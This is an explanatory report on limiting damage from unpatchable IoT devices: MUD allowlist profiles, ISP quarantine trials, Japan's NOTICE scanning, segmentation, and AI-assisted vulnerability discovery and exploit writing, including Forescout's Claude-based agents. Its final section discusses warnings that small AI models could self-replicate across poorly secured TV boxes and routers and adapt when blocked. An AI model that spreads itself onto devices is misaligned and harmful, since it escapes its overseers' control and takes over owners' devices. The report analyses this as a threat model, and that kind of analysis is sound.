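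## Containing a device that cannot be fixed: MUD profiles and provider quarantine

OpenWrt can replace the firmware on some abandoned routers, but not on most cameras, plugs or TV boxes. The network can still limit the damage from these devices. A router can restrict which computers they communicate with, and an internet provider can cut off a household until someone deals with an infected device.

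### How a MUD profile works

A laptop may need to contact almost any computer, but a security camera needs very few. Manufacturer Usage Description (MUD), an IETF standard, relies on this difference. The manufacturer publishes a file listing the connections its product needs, and the network blocks everything else. Lear, Droms and Romascanu (2019), in *Manufacturer Usage Description Specification*, set out the steps:

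1. When a camera joins the network, it sends the web address of its MUD file. It can do this in its DHCP request, the message that asks the router for an IP address.
2. The router passes the web address to a program called the MUD manager, which may run on the router itself.
3. The manager downloads the file from the manufacturer's server and checks its signature.
4. The manager may ask the network's owner to approve the camera.
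5. The manager turns the file into firewall rules and installs them on the router.
6. When the camera disconnects, the manager removes the rules.

Suppose the camera's file lists only the manufacturer's cloud server and a time server.

| Traffic | Result |
|---|---|
| The camera opens a connection to its cloud server | Allowed |
| The camera asks its time server for the time | Allowed |
| The camera looks up a domain name on the home network | Allowed by default |
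| Someone on the internet tries to log in through Telnet | Blocked |
| An infected TV box in the same home contacts the camera | Blocked, if the router filters traffic inside the home |
| The camera has been infected and attacks a website | Blocked |

Mirai relied on open Telnet ports and unrestricted outbound connections, and this profile would block both. It would have protected Xiongmai's cameras much less in 2018, because attackers could reach them through the cloud service that the profile has to allow.

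The file also has to be complete. If the camera downloads firmware from a server that isn't on the list, the router will block its security updates.

Lear and colleagues give unsupported devices as one reason for MUD, though they say it can never replace patching. Each MUD file must state whether the manufacturer still supports the product. A router could use this to warn the owner when support ends, provided the manufacturer updates the entry before it goes out of business.

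### Trials with real equipment

*Securing Small-Business and Home Internet of Things (IoT) Devices* (Dodson, Montgomery et al., 2021) describes four test networks that NIST built with several companies. One used Cisco equipment and a MUD-capable device from Molex. Another also applied rules based on a device's make and model, which could cover devices without a MUD file. A third sorted devices into separate zones, and the fourth ran NIST's own prototype software.

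NIST concluded that MUD was practical and effective. The trials show that a router can enforce a profile once it has one, but they provide little evidence of how well profiles fit ordinary products. The third network, for example, used a prototype device and specially written test files, including one with an invalid signature.

### Making a profile from observed traffic

If the manufacturer doesn't publish a profile, someone else can record the device's traffic and list what it contacts. *Clear as MUD* (2018) did this for 28 consumer devices over six months. A blood pressure monitor needed rules only for looking up its server and uploading measurements.

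Other devices need much looser rules. *Verifying and Monitoring IoTs Network Behavior using MUD Profiles* (2019) gives the example of STUN, a protocol that helps devices communicate through home routers. A device that uses it may need permission to exchange UDP traffic with any server. Many denial-of-service attacks also use UDP, so a profile that allows this wouldn't stop an infected device from joining them.

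*Can Allowlists Capture the Variability of Home IoT Device Network Behavior?* tested whether 24 popular products still worked when they could contact only the servers on an allowlist.

| Source of the list | Products that stopped working |
|---|---|
| Traffic from the same device in the same US lab | 6 of 24 |
| The same traffic, with the device now connected through Germany | 11 of 24 |
| Older traffic from many homes, with whole domains allowed | 2 of 24, and 5 more lost some functions |

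Many failures came from server names that vary by region or change over time. Allowing a whole domain, such as amazon.com, avoids many of these failures but weakens the protection. Many products use Amazon's public cloud, so a rule that allows all of it also lets an infected device contact any attacker who rents a server there.

He and colleagues doubt that a list of allowed servers could work for media streaming devices, because these devices contacted such varied servers. This limitation matters because Kimwolf infected many TV boxes.

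Recorded traffic can also miss rare events such as firmware updates. *From Source Code to Network Profile* (Lotto, Almenhali and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using a language model and fixed checks to find the connections in a product's source code. The tool produced the expected profile for a collection of three common networking programs, which is a much easier test than a camera's entire firmware. It also needs the source code, which owners of abandoned devices rarely have.

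### Why abandoned devices rarely have a profile

Nobody seems to have counted the products that come with a MUD profile, but the number is probably small. He et al. say that manufacturers mostly haven't made profiles, and *Closing the Loop* (2026) cites a 2020 survey with the same finding. In September 2026, Lotto et al. still described adoption as limited.

Abandoned devices are especially unlikely to have a MUD file. The IETF published the MUD standard in March 2019, and a device made before then would normally need new firmware to send the file's address. The manufacturer also has to keep the file online. If the server disappears, a router that already has a copy can keep using it, but a replacement router would have nothing to download.

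If the manufacturer's domain lapses, its next owner could publish a more permissive MUD file. Lear and colleagues advise MUD managers to check whether a domain has changed owners. They acknowledge that this check doesn't protect a newly installed manager, which has no earlier record for comparison.

The standard lets a router identify an older device in some other way and find a profile for it, and someone other than the manufacturer can sign the profile. Volunteers could maintain profiles for abandoned cameras, much as they maintain OpenWrt for routers. The results from He and colleagues suggest this could work for many products.

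An infected device may also misidentify itself by sending the address of another product's genuine but looser profile, as *FIDEM* (Lotto, Sciancalepore and colleagues, 2026) explains. The standard includes a certificate method that makes this harder, but current systems use the insecure DHCP method because it is easier to set up. FIDEM adds a cryptographic proof to DHCP in about five milliseconds, but existing devices would need new firmware to use it.

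### Quarantine by the internet provider

A provider can act after a device is infected, without knowing which device it is. Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* with a European provider that had several million customers. When the provider learned that a home had a Mirai infection, it could move the connection into a "walled garden", where the household could reach only 41 approved domains, including webmail and online banking. Any other page led to a notice with cleaning instructions.

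Customers could release themselves from quarantine by filling in a form describing the steps they had taken. They lost this option after repeated quarantines, and the provider released everyone after 30 days.

From November 2017 to April 2018, the researchers randomly assigned infected customers to three groups:

| Group | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median infection time |
|---|---|---|---|
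| Quarantine, with an email | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |
| Email only | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| No notice during those 14 days | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |

They watched for another 21 days and counted a customer as still infected if Mirai reappeared. This probably makes the cleaning rates too low, because some of these cases were new infections.

Quarantine cleaned 18 percentage points more homes than doing nothing. Because the groups were small, the true difference could be anywhere from about 3 to 33 points. If it is 18 points, the provider has to disconnect five or six households for each extra one it cleans, since most of the others would have become clean anyway. Email alone made no measurable difference.

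Many devices probably became clean because someone restarted them, which removes Mirai. On the provider's business network, where nobody received a notice and equipment is more likely to stay on, only 58% were clean after 14 days.

### Why so few homes were infected again

When Çetin and colleagues restarted seven vulnerable devices in a lab, Mirai reinfected six of them in less than an hour on average, and the router in under two minutes. The seventh, a camera, stayed clean for 48 hours because its Telnet service refused all logins for 30 minutes after a wrong password.

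Results were much better in real homes. The researchers followed 97 customers whom the provider had quarantined before the randomised trial, and only five had another infection in the next five months.

Interviews suggest one reason. Of 60 customers who remembered reading a notice, 22 had disconnected a device and only one mentioned updating firmware. Disconnecting is a good result for a device with no available fix. About a third of quarantined customers told the provider they had run antivirus software on a PC, which does nothing for an infected camera, but many of them also unplugged something.

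It can't be the whole explanation, because most customers who received no notice also stayed clean for at least three weeks. Çetin and colleagues couldn't explain this.

These results may not apply to newer malware. NICT, Japan's national communications research institute, found that infections by other IoT malware outnumbered Mirai's in 2025. If malware survives a restart, as XCPE's does, far fewer devices would become clean on their own.

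Providers also have little reason to pay for quarantine. In the earlier group of 97, 18 customers said they couldn't work while disconnected and five threatened to leave. Çetin and colleagues suggest that governments may have to make providers responsible for dealing with infections.

### Warning owners before an infection

*Tell Me You Fixed It* (2019) tested quarantine on customers whose servers could be used to magnify denial-of-service attacks, whether or not the servers were infected. Of the quarantined customers, 87% fixed the problem, compared with 76% of those who only got an email and just over half of those who got nothing. Email seems to have helped here, unlike in the Mirai trial.

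Japan's NOTICE project, which began on February 20, 2019, warns owners nationwide about devices with easily guessed passwords. NICT looks for these devices and tells the internet provider, which identifies the customer and sends an alert. According to the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, the government first changed the law to give NICT this task. Infosec Institute's *Japan's IoT scanning project looks for vulnerable IoT devices* describes a plan to test some 200 million devices with about a hundred passwords.

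A second phase began in April 2024 and brought in device manufacturers. Takashima (2026) reports in *IoT は増え続けるのに、なぜセキュリティは追いつかないのか* that 96 providers and ten manufacturers were taking part by 2026.

NOTICE asks owners to act but doesn't disconnect them, and the mixed results for email are a reason to be cautious about its effect. It also can't easily find a TV box behind a home router. Japan began a separate effort against residential proxies in July 2026. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Promoting Public-Private Collaboration to Counter Cyberattacks That Abuse Household IoT Devices* (2026) links these proxies to about 3 billion yen of online banking fraud in 2024.

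### What homes can borrow from factories

Factories and hospitals have long had equipment that they can't patch. Lee (2026), in *Securing the unpatchable in an age of AI-driven vulnerabilities*, an article from Cisco's security research group, recommends three measures for them:

- make an inventory of the vulnerable equipment
- put it on a separate part of the network that only approved machines can reach, which is called segmentation
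- place a firewall in front of it that recognises and blocks known attacks, which is called virtual patching

Segmentation carries over best to a home. Many routers offer a guest network, and an old camera on it normally can't reach the family's laptops. But a guest network may let its own devices communicate with one another. Kimwolf spread from proxies already inside homes, so putting visitors' phones and an old TV box on the same guest network could increase the risk. The router also needs to block traffic between guest devices.

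Virtual patching could have helped protect D-Link's storage devices. Owners never use the "messagebus" account, so a firewall could have dropped every web request containing that name without disrupting anything. But few homes have a firewall that can do this, and someone has to keep writing new rules for it, each of which blocks only a known attack.

Encryption makes virtual patching harder still. If the attacker's request is encrypted, the firewall can read its destination but not the account name inside. A company may be able to decrypt the traffic at its firewall, but few households could set this up. MUD and segmentation mostly avoid the problem because they filter by address.

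Lee also warns that, for convenience, staff often reconnect equipment meant to stay off the network. The same is likely at home, where someone may reconnect an old TV to the Wi-Fi to watch a film.

### When the router is the weak device

MUD, guest networks and home firewalls usually depend on the router to enforce their rules. An attacker who controls the router can delete the rules and reach every device behind the router. In the KV botnet and AryStinger, the outdated device was often the router. An attack like WPSplinter comes in over Wi-Fi, so it never passes through a firewall on the internet connection.

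The provider can still help from outside the home by blocking a dangerous port or quarantining the connection. An owner could also put a newer router between the old one and the internet, but anyone who buys a new router for this might as well replace the old one with it.

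## Forescout's AI search for flaws in embedded network software

A firewall rule that blocks one known attack on an old camera may not protect it from the next flaw someone finds, and AI has made flaws much cheaper to find. *AI found widespread IoT vulnerabilities more quickly and cheaply than humans could* (Geller, 2026) describes a study that the security firm Forescout published on November 12. Forescout's researchers used AI to find 99 flaws in the networking code of connected devices in 90 hours. They estimated that the same work would have taken nine months without AI.

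### How the search worked

Every device on the internet needs a TCP/IP stack, the software that sends and receives its network traffic. Companies often reuse the same stack in factory equipment, medical devices and network products. Forescout's *How Embedded TCP/IP Stacks Breed Critical Vulnerabilities*, slides from a 2020 conference, explains why attackers like these stacks. They are reachable from outside, often have extensive control of the device, and can stay vulnerable for years.

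Forescout had already searched 14 stacks in Project Memoria, which ran for 18 months in 2020 and 2021 and found almost 100 flaws. The new study covered ten stacks, seven of them from the earlier project. Pogorelec (2026), in *AI uncovers flaws in discontinued devices with no vendor left*, explains the method:

1. The researchers used records of past investigations to write 32 scanning rules, each describing a common kind of mistake. They checked and refined the rules before using them.
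2. Code scanners applied the rules and flagged suspicious code.
3. AI agents, built on Anthropic's Claude models, examined whether an attacker could reach that code and exploit it.
4. The system tried to run the software and produce a test that triggered the flaw. The researchers could step in and guide it.

A device might set aside 64 bytes of memory for a name that arrives over the network. If someone sends 200 bytes and the code copies them all, the last 136 overwrite whatever comes next in memory, which can let an attacker take control. A scanner can flag the copying but may miss a check elsewhere in the program that already rejects names longer than 64 bytes. Looking for such a check means following the data through the whole program, which is slow for a person.

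### From 362 findings to 99 flaws

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Initial findings | 362 |
| Left after removing duplicates | 312 |
| Confirmed by testing and review | 99 |
| Previously unknown | 66 |
| New flaws that Forescout reported to vendors and maintainers | 54 |

Testing confirmed only about a third of the 312 candidates. Without it, vendors would have received about two false or unproven reports for every genuine one.

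Of the new flaws, 52% were of high or critical severity. Finding 66 is striking because Forescout had already studied most of these stacks, although some of the flaws may be in the three it hadn't studied.

*AI cuts networking flaw hunting to 90 hours* (Sugue, 2026) reports that the system found only 40% of the flaws already known in these stacks. If those are the 33 confirmed flaws that weren't new, the system missed about 50 of about 82 known flaws. That is a poor result for rules based partly on past research, and it suggests that these stacks contain more unknown flaws than the 66 it found.

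### What the time and cost leave out

The 90 hours include about 10 hours of automated analysis and 80 of validation. They exclude the time spent building the system, which involved writing the rules, preparing environments to run the software and improving the agents' instructions. Some of the earlier manual work went into the rules, so the 90-hour result partly depends on the nine months of manual work it is supposed to replace.

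If the nine-month estimate means one person working full time, that is about 1,400 hours, and AI made the search about 16 times faster. The speedup would be larger if the estimate assumes a team. It would be smaller if it included the time spent building the system, but Forescout can reuse the system on other software.

The AI models cost between $1,200 and $2,300, or about $12 to $23 per confirmed flaw. Sugue's much lower figure of $2.58 per finding is the $935 cost of the automated code analysis divided by all 362 initial findings, most of which were duplicates or never confirmed.

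Neither figure includes the researchers' pay. If a person worked all 80 hours of validation at $75 an hour, their pay would add $6,000, several times the cost of the models. Daniel dos Santos, Forescout's head of research, says the work still needs experts but takes them far less time.

Attackers usually have to work without source code, because most vendors publish only compiled firmware. Forescout found that analysing compiled software cost about six times as much as analysing source code and took twice as long. The automated analysis averaged $93.50 per stack, so a compiled stack would cost at most about $560 to analyse. If 100,000 devices used that stack, the search would cost an attacker about half a cent per device.

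### Products with nobody to fix them

Siemens has identified affected building controllers in its APOGEE, Desigo and TALON product lines, and other vendors are still checking their products. Some flaws are in discontinued devices that no longer have a vendor to patch them, according to Pogorelec. Forescout hadn't reported 12 of the new flaws, and there may be nobody to report some of those to.

Project Memoria gives some idea of what may happen next. CIO World Asia's *Industrial device vulnerabilities increase* (2022) describes a follow-up two years after the first disclosures, which found that the number of exposed devices running vulnerable software had fallen in some cases and risen in others. Owners retiring old equipment could explain the falls, but the rises suggest that people were still connecting vulnerable devices to the internet long after researchers had published the flaws.

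Forescout has a commercial interest in these results because it sells products that identify and contain vulnerable devices. Its chief executive, Barry Mainz, said that containing risk "rather than patching, must be the priority" and then recommended the company's own product. Forescout also uses its research to improve one of its security platforms. This interest is little reason to doubt the flaws, since vendors can check them and Siemens has confirmed some, but it is more reason to be cautious about the advice. If a device still gets updates, patching removes the flaw, while containment leaves it in place.

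Forescout's researchers recommend faster patching where a fix exists. They also suggest turning off services such as Telnet and web administration pages, which many router owners could do themselves at no cost.

### AI and router firmware

Kaiser found WPSplinter in less than a week with AI, which shows that the same approach works on home routers. Forescout had earlier found 14 flaws in DrayTek routers, but that work needed a lot of reverse engineering, the slow process of working out how compiled software behaves.

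Some vendors encrypt their firmware files, partly to make this harder. Nozomi Networks' *Firmware Archaeology Toolset* describes AI-assisted tools that the security firm presented at the DEF CON hacking conference. Starting from encrypted firmware, Nozomi's researchers found a way to take over the device remotely without the owner clicking on anything. Nozomi has released the tools, so both other researchers and attackers can use them.

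*Firmware to Root in 30 Minutes* (Zaltzman, 2026) describes a test in which another security firm, Claroty, gave an AI agent limited resources to see how quickly and cheaply it could reproduce three flaws the firm had found in refrigeration controllers. The 30 minutes in the title is impressive, but reproducing a known flaw is easier than finding a new one, because the researchers know there is something to find and can tell when the agent is right.

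### From a flaw to a working attack

An attacker who has found a flaw still has to write an exploit. Forescout tests how well AI models do both, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Commercial AI Models Show Rapid Gains in Vulnerability Research* reports the results for 50 commercial, open-source and underground models. In 2025, 55% of models failed basic tasks in finding flaws and 93% failed to develop an exploit. In 2026, all models completed the basic tasks, and half could write a working exploit on their own.

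Exploits for real devices can be harder to write. A memory-handling flaw may need a different exploit for each model, because the processor and memory layout differ. In another experiment, Forescout's researchers used Claude to adapt an exploit for a flaw in Nucleus FTP, a file-transfer program, to another industrial controller. Cybersecurity Dive reports that an attacker would still face significant hurdles without human guidance. TechRadar's *AI is getting closer to being able to exploit OT* says the AI cost over $500 and that such attacks are impractical for criminals.

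The need for an expert is probably a bigger obstacle than the cost, since $500 is very little for someone who hopes to infect 100,000 routers. Forescout wrote in its report that "substantial barriers remain" but that the cost and expertise needed could fall substantially as models improve, according to ITPro's *Security researchers warn of AI-powered PLC attacks in wake of Siemens advisories*.

Exploits for many consumer devices were already easy to write without AI. The 2024 attack on D-Link's storage devices needed one web request, and AI can't make that much easier. AI helps attackers most with complicated memory flaws, such as those in TCP/IP stacks and Broadcom's Wi-Fi code.

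AI has also produced a lot of exploit code that doesn't work. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck had reviewed more than 17,800 public exploits and write-ups by mid-August 2026, a pace that would put its total for the year about 40% above 2025. But fake AI-written exploits are now common for well-known flaws, and the most common reason VulnCheck rejects a GitHub entry is that it contains no exploit. Counting published exploits therefore overstates how many new attacks are available.

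### Repairing firmware without the source code

AI could also help people write fixes for devices whose vendors have stopped. Someone without the source code would have to repair the compiled firmware directly:

1. Find the faulty instructions in the firmware image.
2. Write new ones, for example to reject any name longer than 64 bytes. They have to fit into the existing program, often by jumping to an unused area of memory and back.
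3. Rebuild the image and update its checksums.
4. Test it on the device.
5. Sign it and deliver it to owners.

AI models that can find flaws in compiled software can already do much of the first step, and they can plausibly help with the next two. Testing is harder to automate. An emulator can show that an exploit no longer works, but probably not that the Wi-Fi is still reliable after a week. A mistake could brick thousands of devices, so somebody needs to test on the actual hardware.

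Forescout studied how well AI finds and exploits flaws but not how well it repairs them, so it is uncertain how well AI would do the whole job. A host of a podcast from Eclypsium, a firmware security company, argued that AI may speed up discovery more than repair. Another host thought AI could help companies judge the risk of installing an update if it had reliable data.

Even a perfect repair needs an update channel to reach devices. Volunteers could publish a repair for a device that accepts unsigned firmware, but most owners would never hear of it. A device that checks signatures would reject any repair not signed with the vendor's key.

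Volunteers could sometimes use a flaw to get around the signature check, because an exploit that gives an attacker full control of a router can also let its owner install different firmware. But a secure bootloader would not start the modified firmware, so the repair would have to exist only in memory and would disappear at the next restart, as Hajime's port blocking does.

AI repair looks more promising for vendors that still exist. They usually have the rest of the update channel and mainly lack programmers willing to work on an old product. D-Link said it left its storage devices unfixed because development had ceased. That explanation is less convincing if AI can write the patch and a small team can test it.

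### A fix that exists but travels slowly

Delivering a firmware fix can take a long time even when companies cooperate. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) describes one example, a flaw in EDK II, open-source code that most server makers use for the firmware that starts the machine. The flaw is in the part that loads an operating system over the network.

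An attacker who can reach the server while it starts this way can send it oversized error messages. According to ThreatRoundup's *Google and Anthropic AI Both Found the 18-Year-Old UEFI Boot Bug* (2026), this reliably crashes the start-up, but taking control also requires knowing which firmware build the server runs. In lab tests, Google's engineers used the flaw to start an unsigned operating system despite Secure Boot, a check meant to prevent this.

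| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May | Google's AI system found the flaw |
| Early September | An unreleased Anthropic model found it independently |
| October 15 | EDK II's developers added the fix to the source code |
| November 11–13 | Dates of the repaired firmware from the server maker HPE |
| November 30 | Anthropic published its account and said the fix could take months to reach servers |

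The HPE dates come from AIAIAI.FYI's *Google and Anthropic AI models find 18-year-old EDK II flaw* (2026). Firmware updates were still rolling out in early December, according to The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026).

HPE released the first of these updates more than five months after Google's discovery, and each company that runs the servers then has to install them. These conditions are close to ideal for updating, because server makers have paying customers who employ people to install updates. Home routers have neither advantage, and some still lacked Broadcom's 2018 patch more than seven years later.

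The case also suggests that secrecy protects owners for less time than it used to. Nobody had publicly reported the mistake since 2008, until two AI systems found it within about four months of each other. Anyone else with a capable model could presumably have found it too, so a researcher who keeps quiet about a flaw in an abandoned camera can be less confident that it will stay hidden.

### Do attackers need new flaws?

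Attackers are known to exploit about 1.4% of recorded flaws, according to VulnCheck figures reported in Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). That share has barely changed, even though the number of recorded flaws passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than twice the total for 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI.

This is good evidence that finding flaws isn't what limits most attackers. But if the share of flaws that attackers exploit stays the same while the total doubles, the number of exploited flaws doubles too. At 1.4%, about 1,400 of 100,000 flaws would be exploited, compared with fewer than 700 in 2025.

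The average also covers all kinds of software, including programs that few attackers care about. It may miss attacks on cheap devices, since nobody investigates most infected cameras. Some device flaws, such as WPSplinter, have no CVE record.

The botnets are stronger evidence that attackers can succeed without new flaws. Mirai started with 62 factory logins, Kimwolf used a debugging service with no password, and AryStinger relied on flaws from 2013 and 2016. In October 2026, attackers were still trying to exploit Realtek's Jungle SDK to spread a botnet called Cling (The Hacker News, *Realtek Jungle SDK Exploit Attempts Deliver Cling Botnet With STUN-Based C2*, 2026). If a router already has a flaw that anyone can exploit and nobody will fix, finding ten more hardly changes the danger to its owner and mainly makes virtual patching harder.

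### Which devices cheap discovery endangers

Cheap searches for flaws matter most for a device that gets no updates but has no publicly known flaw. Such a device may be fairly safe today only because nobody has examined it closely. This is especially true of old models with few users, which were rarely worth months of work but could be worth a search that costs a few hundred dollars.

Suppose a router model reaches end of life with five serious flaws that nobody has found, and people find each one at a rate of 5% a year. The first discovery then takes four years on average. If AI makes people ten times faster at finding flaws, the average falls to about five months. With the six-year mean life assumed earlier, about half the routers would still be in use after four years, compared with about 94% after five months. The discovery rates are invented to illustrate how AI could expose many more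 devices without adding any new flaws.

The same search can improve supported devices. Lee points out that each patch removes a mistake, so software gradually improves if organisations can keep up with the patches. Vendors can also run the search themselves before releasing a product. An abandoned device gets none of this benefit, so AI widens the safety gap between routers that get updates and routers that don't.

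This makes the last months of support more valuable. A vendor could search its firmware with AI before support ends and fix what it finds in a final update. If it found and fixed four of the five flaws in the example, the average wait for the last one would be two years even at the faster rate. Forescout's system missed about 60% of known flaws, so one search probably wouldn't find four of the five, but a vendor has the source code and can repeat the search.

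### AI models running on the devices

So far, the AI in these examples has run on powerful computers elsewhere. In October 2026, Anthropic warned in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that small AI models might soon be able to spread by themselves across poorly secured devices. In *Small AI Models Could Soon Self-Replicate on IoT Devices, Anthropic Warns*, Kovacs (2026) reports experiments showing that even cheap TV boxes can run capable models. There are good reasons to doubt that this would be worse than an ordinary worm. Running a model on a TV box is much easier than spreading from one box to another, and most cameras and routers have far less memory. Mirai needed only a fixed list of passwords, so criminals may see little reason to use a larger and slower program. An AI worm would be more worrying if it could adapt when its first method failed,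 because fixing one weakness might not stop it. It would still need a way into the first device, which the open debugging service on many TV boxes already provides.
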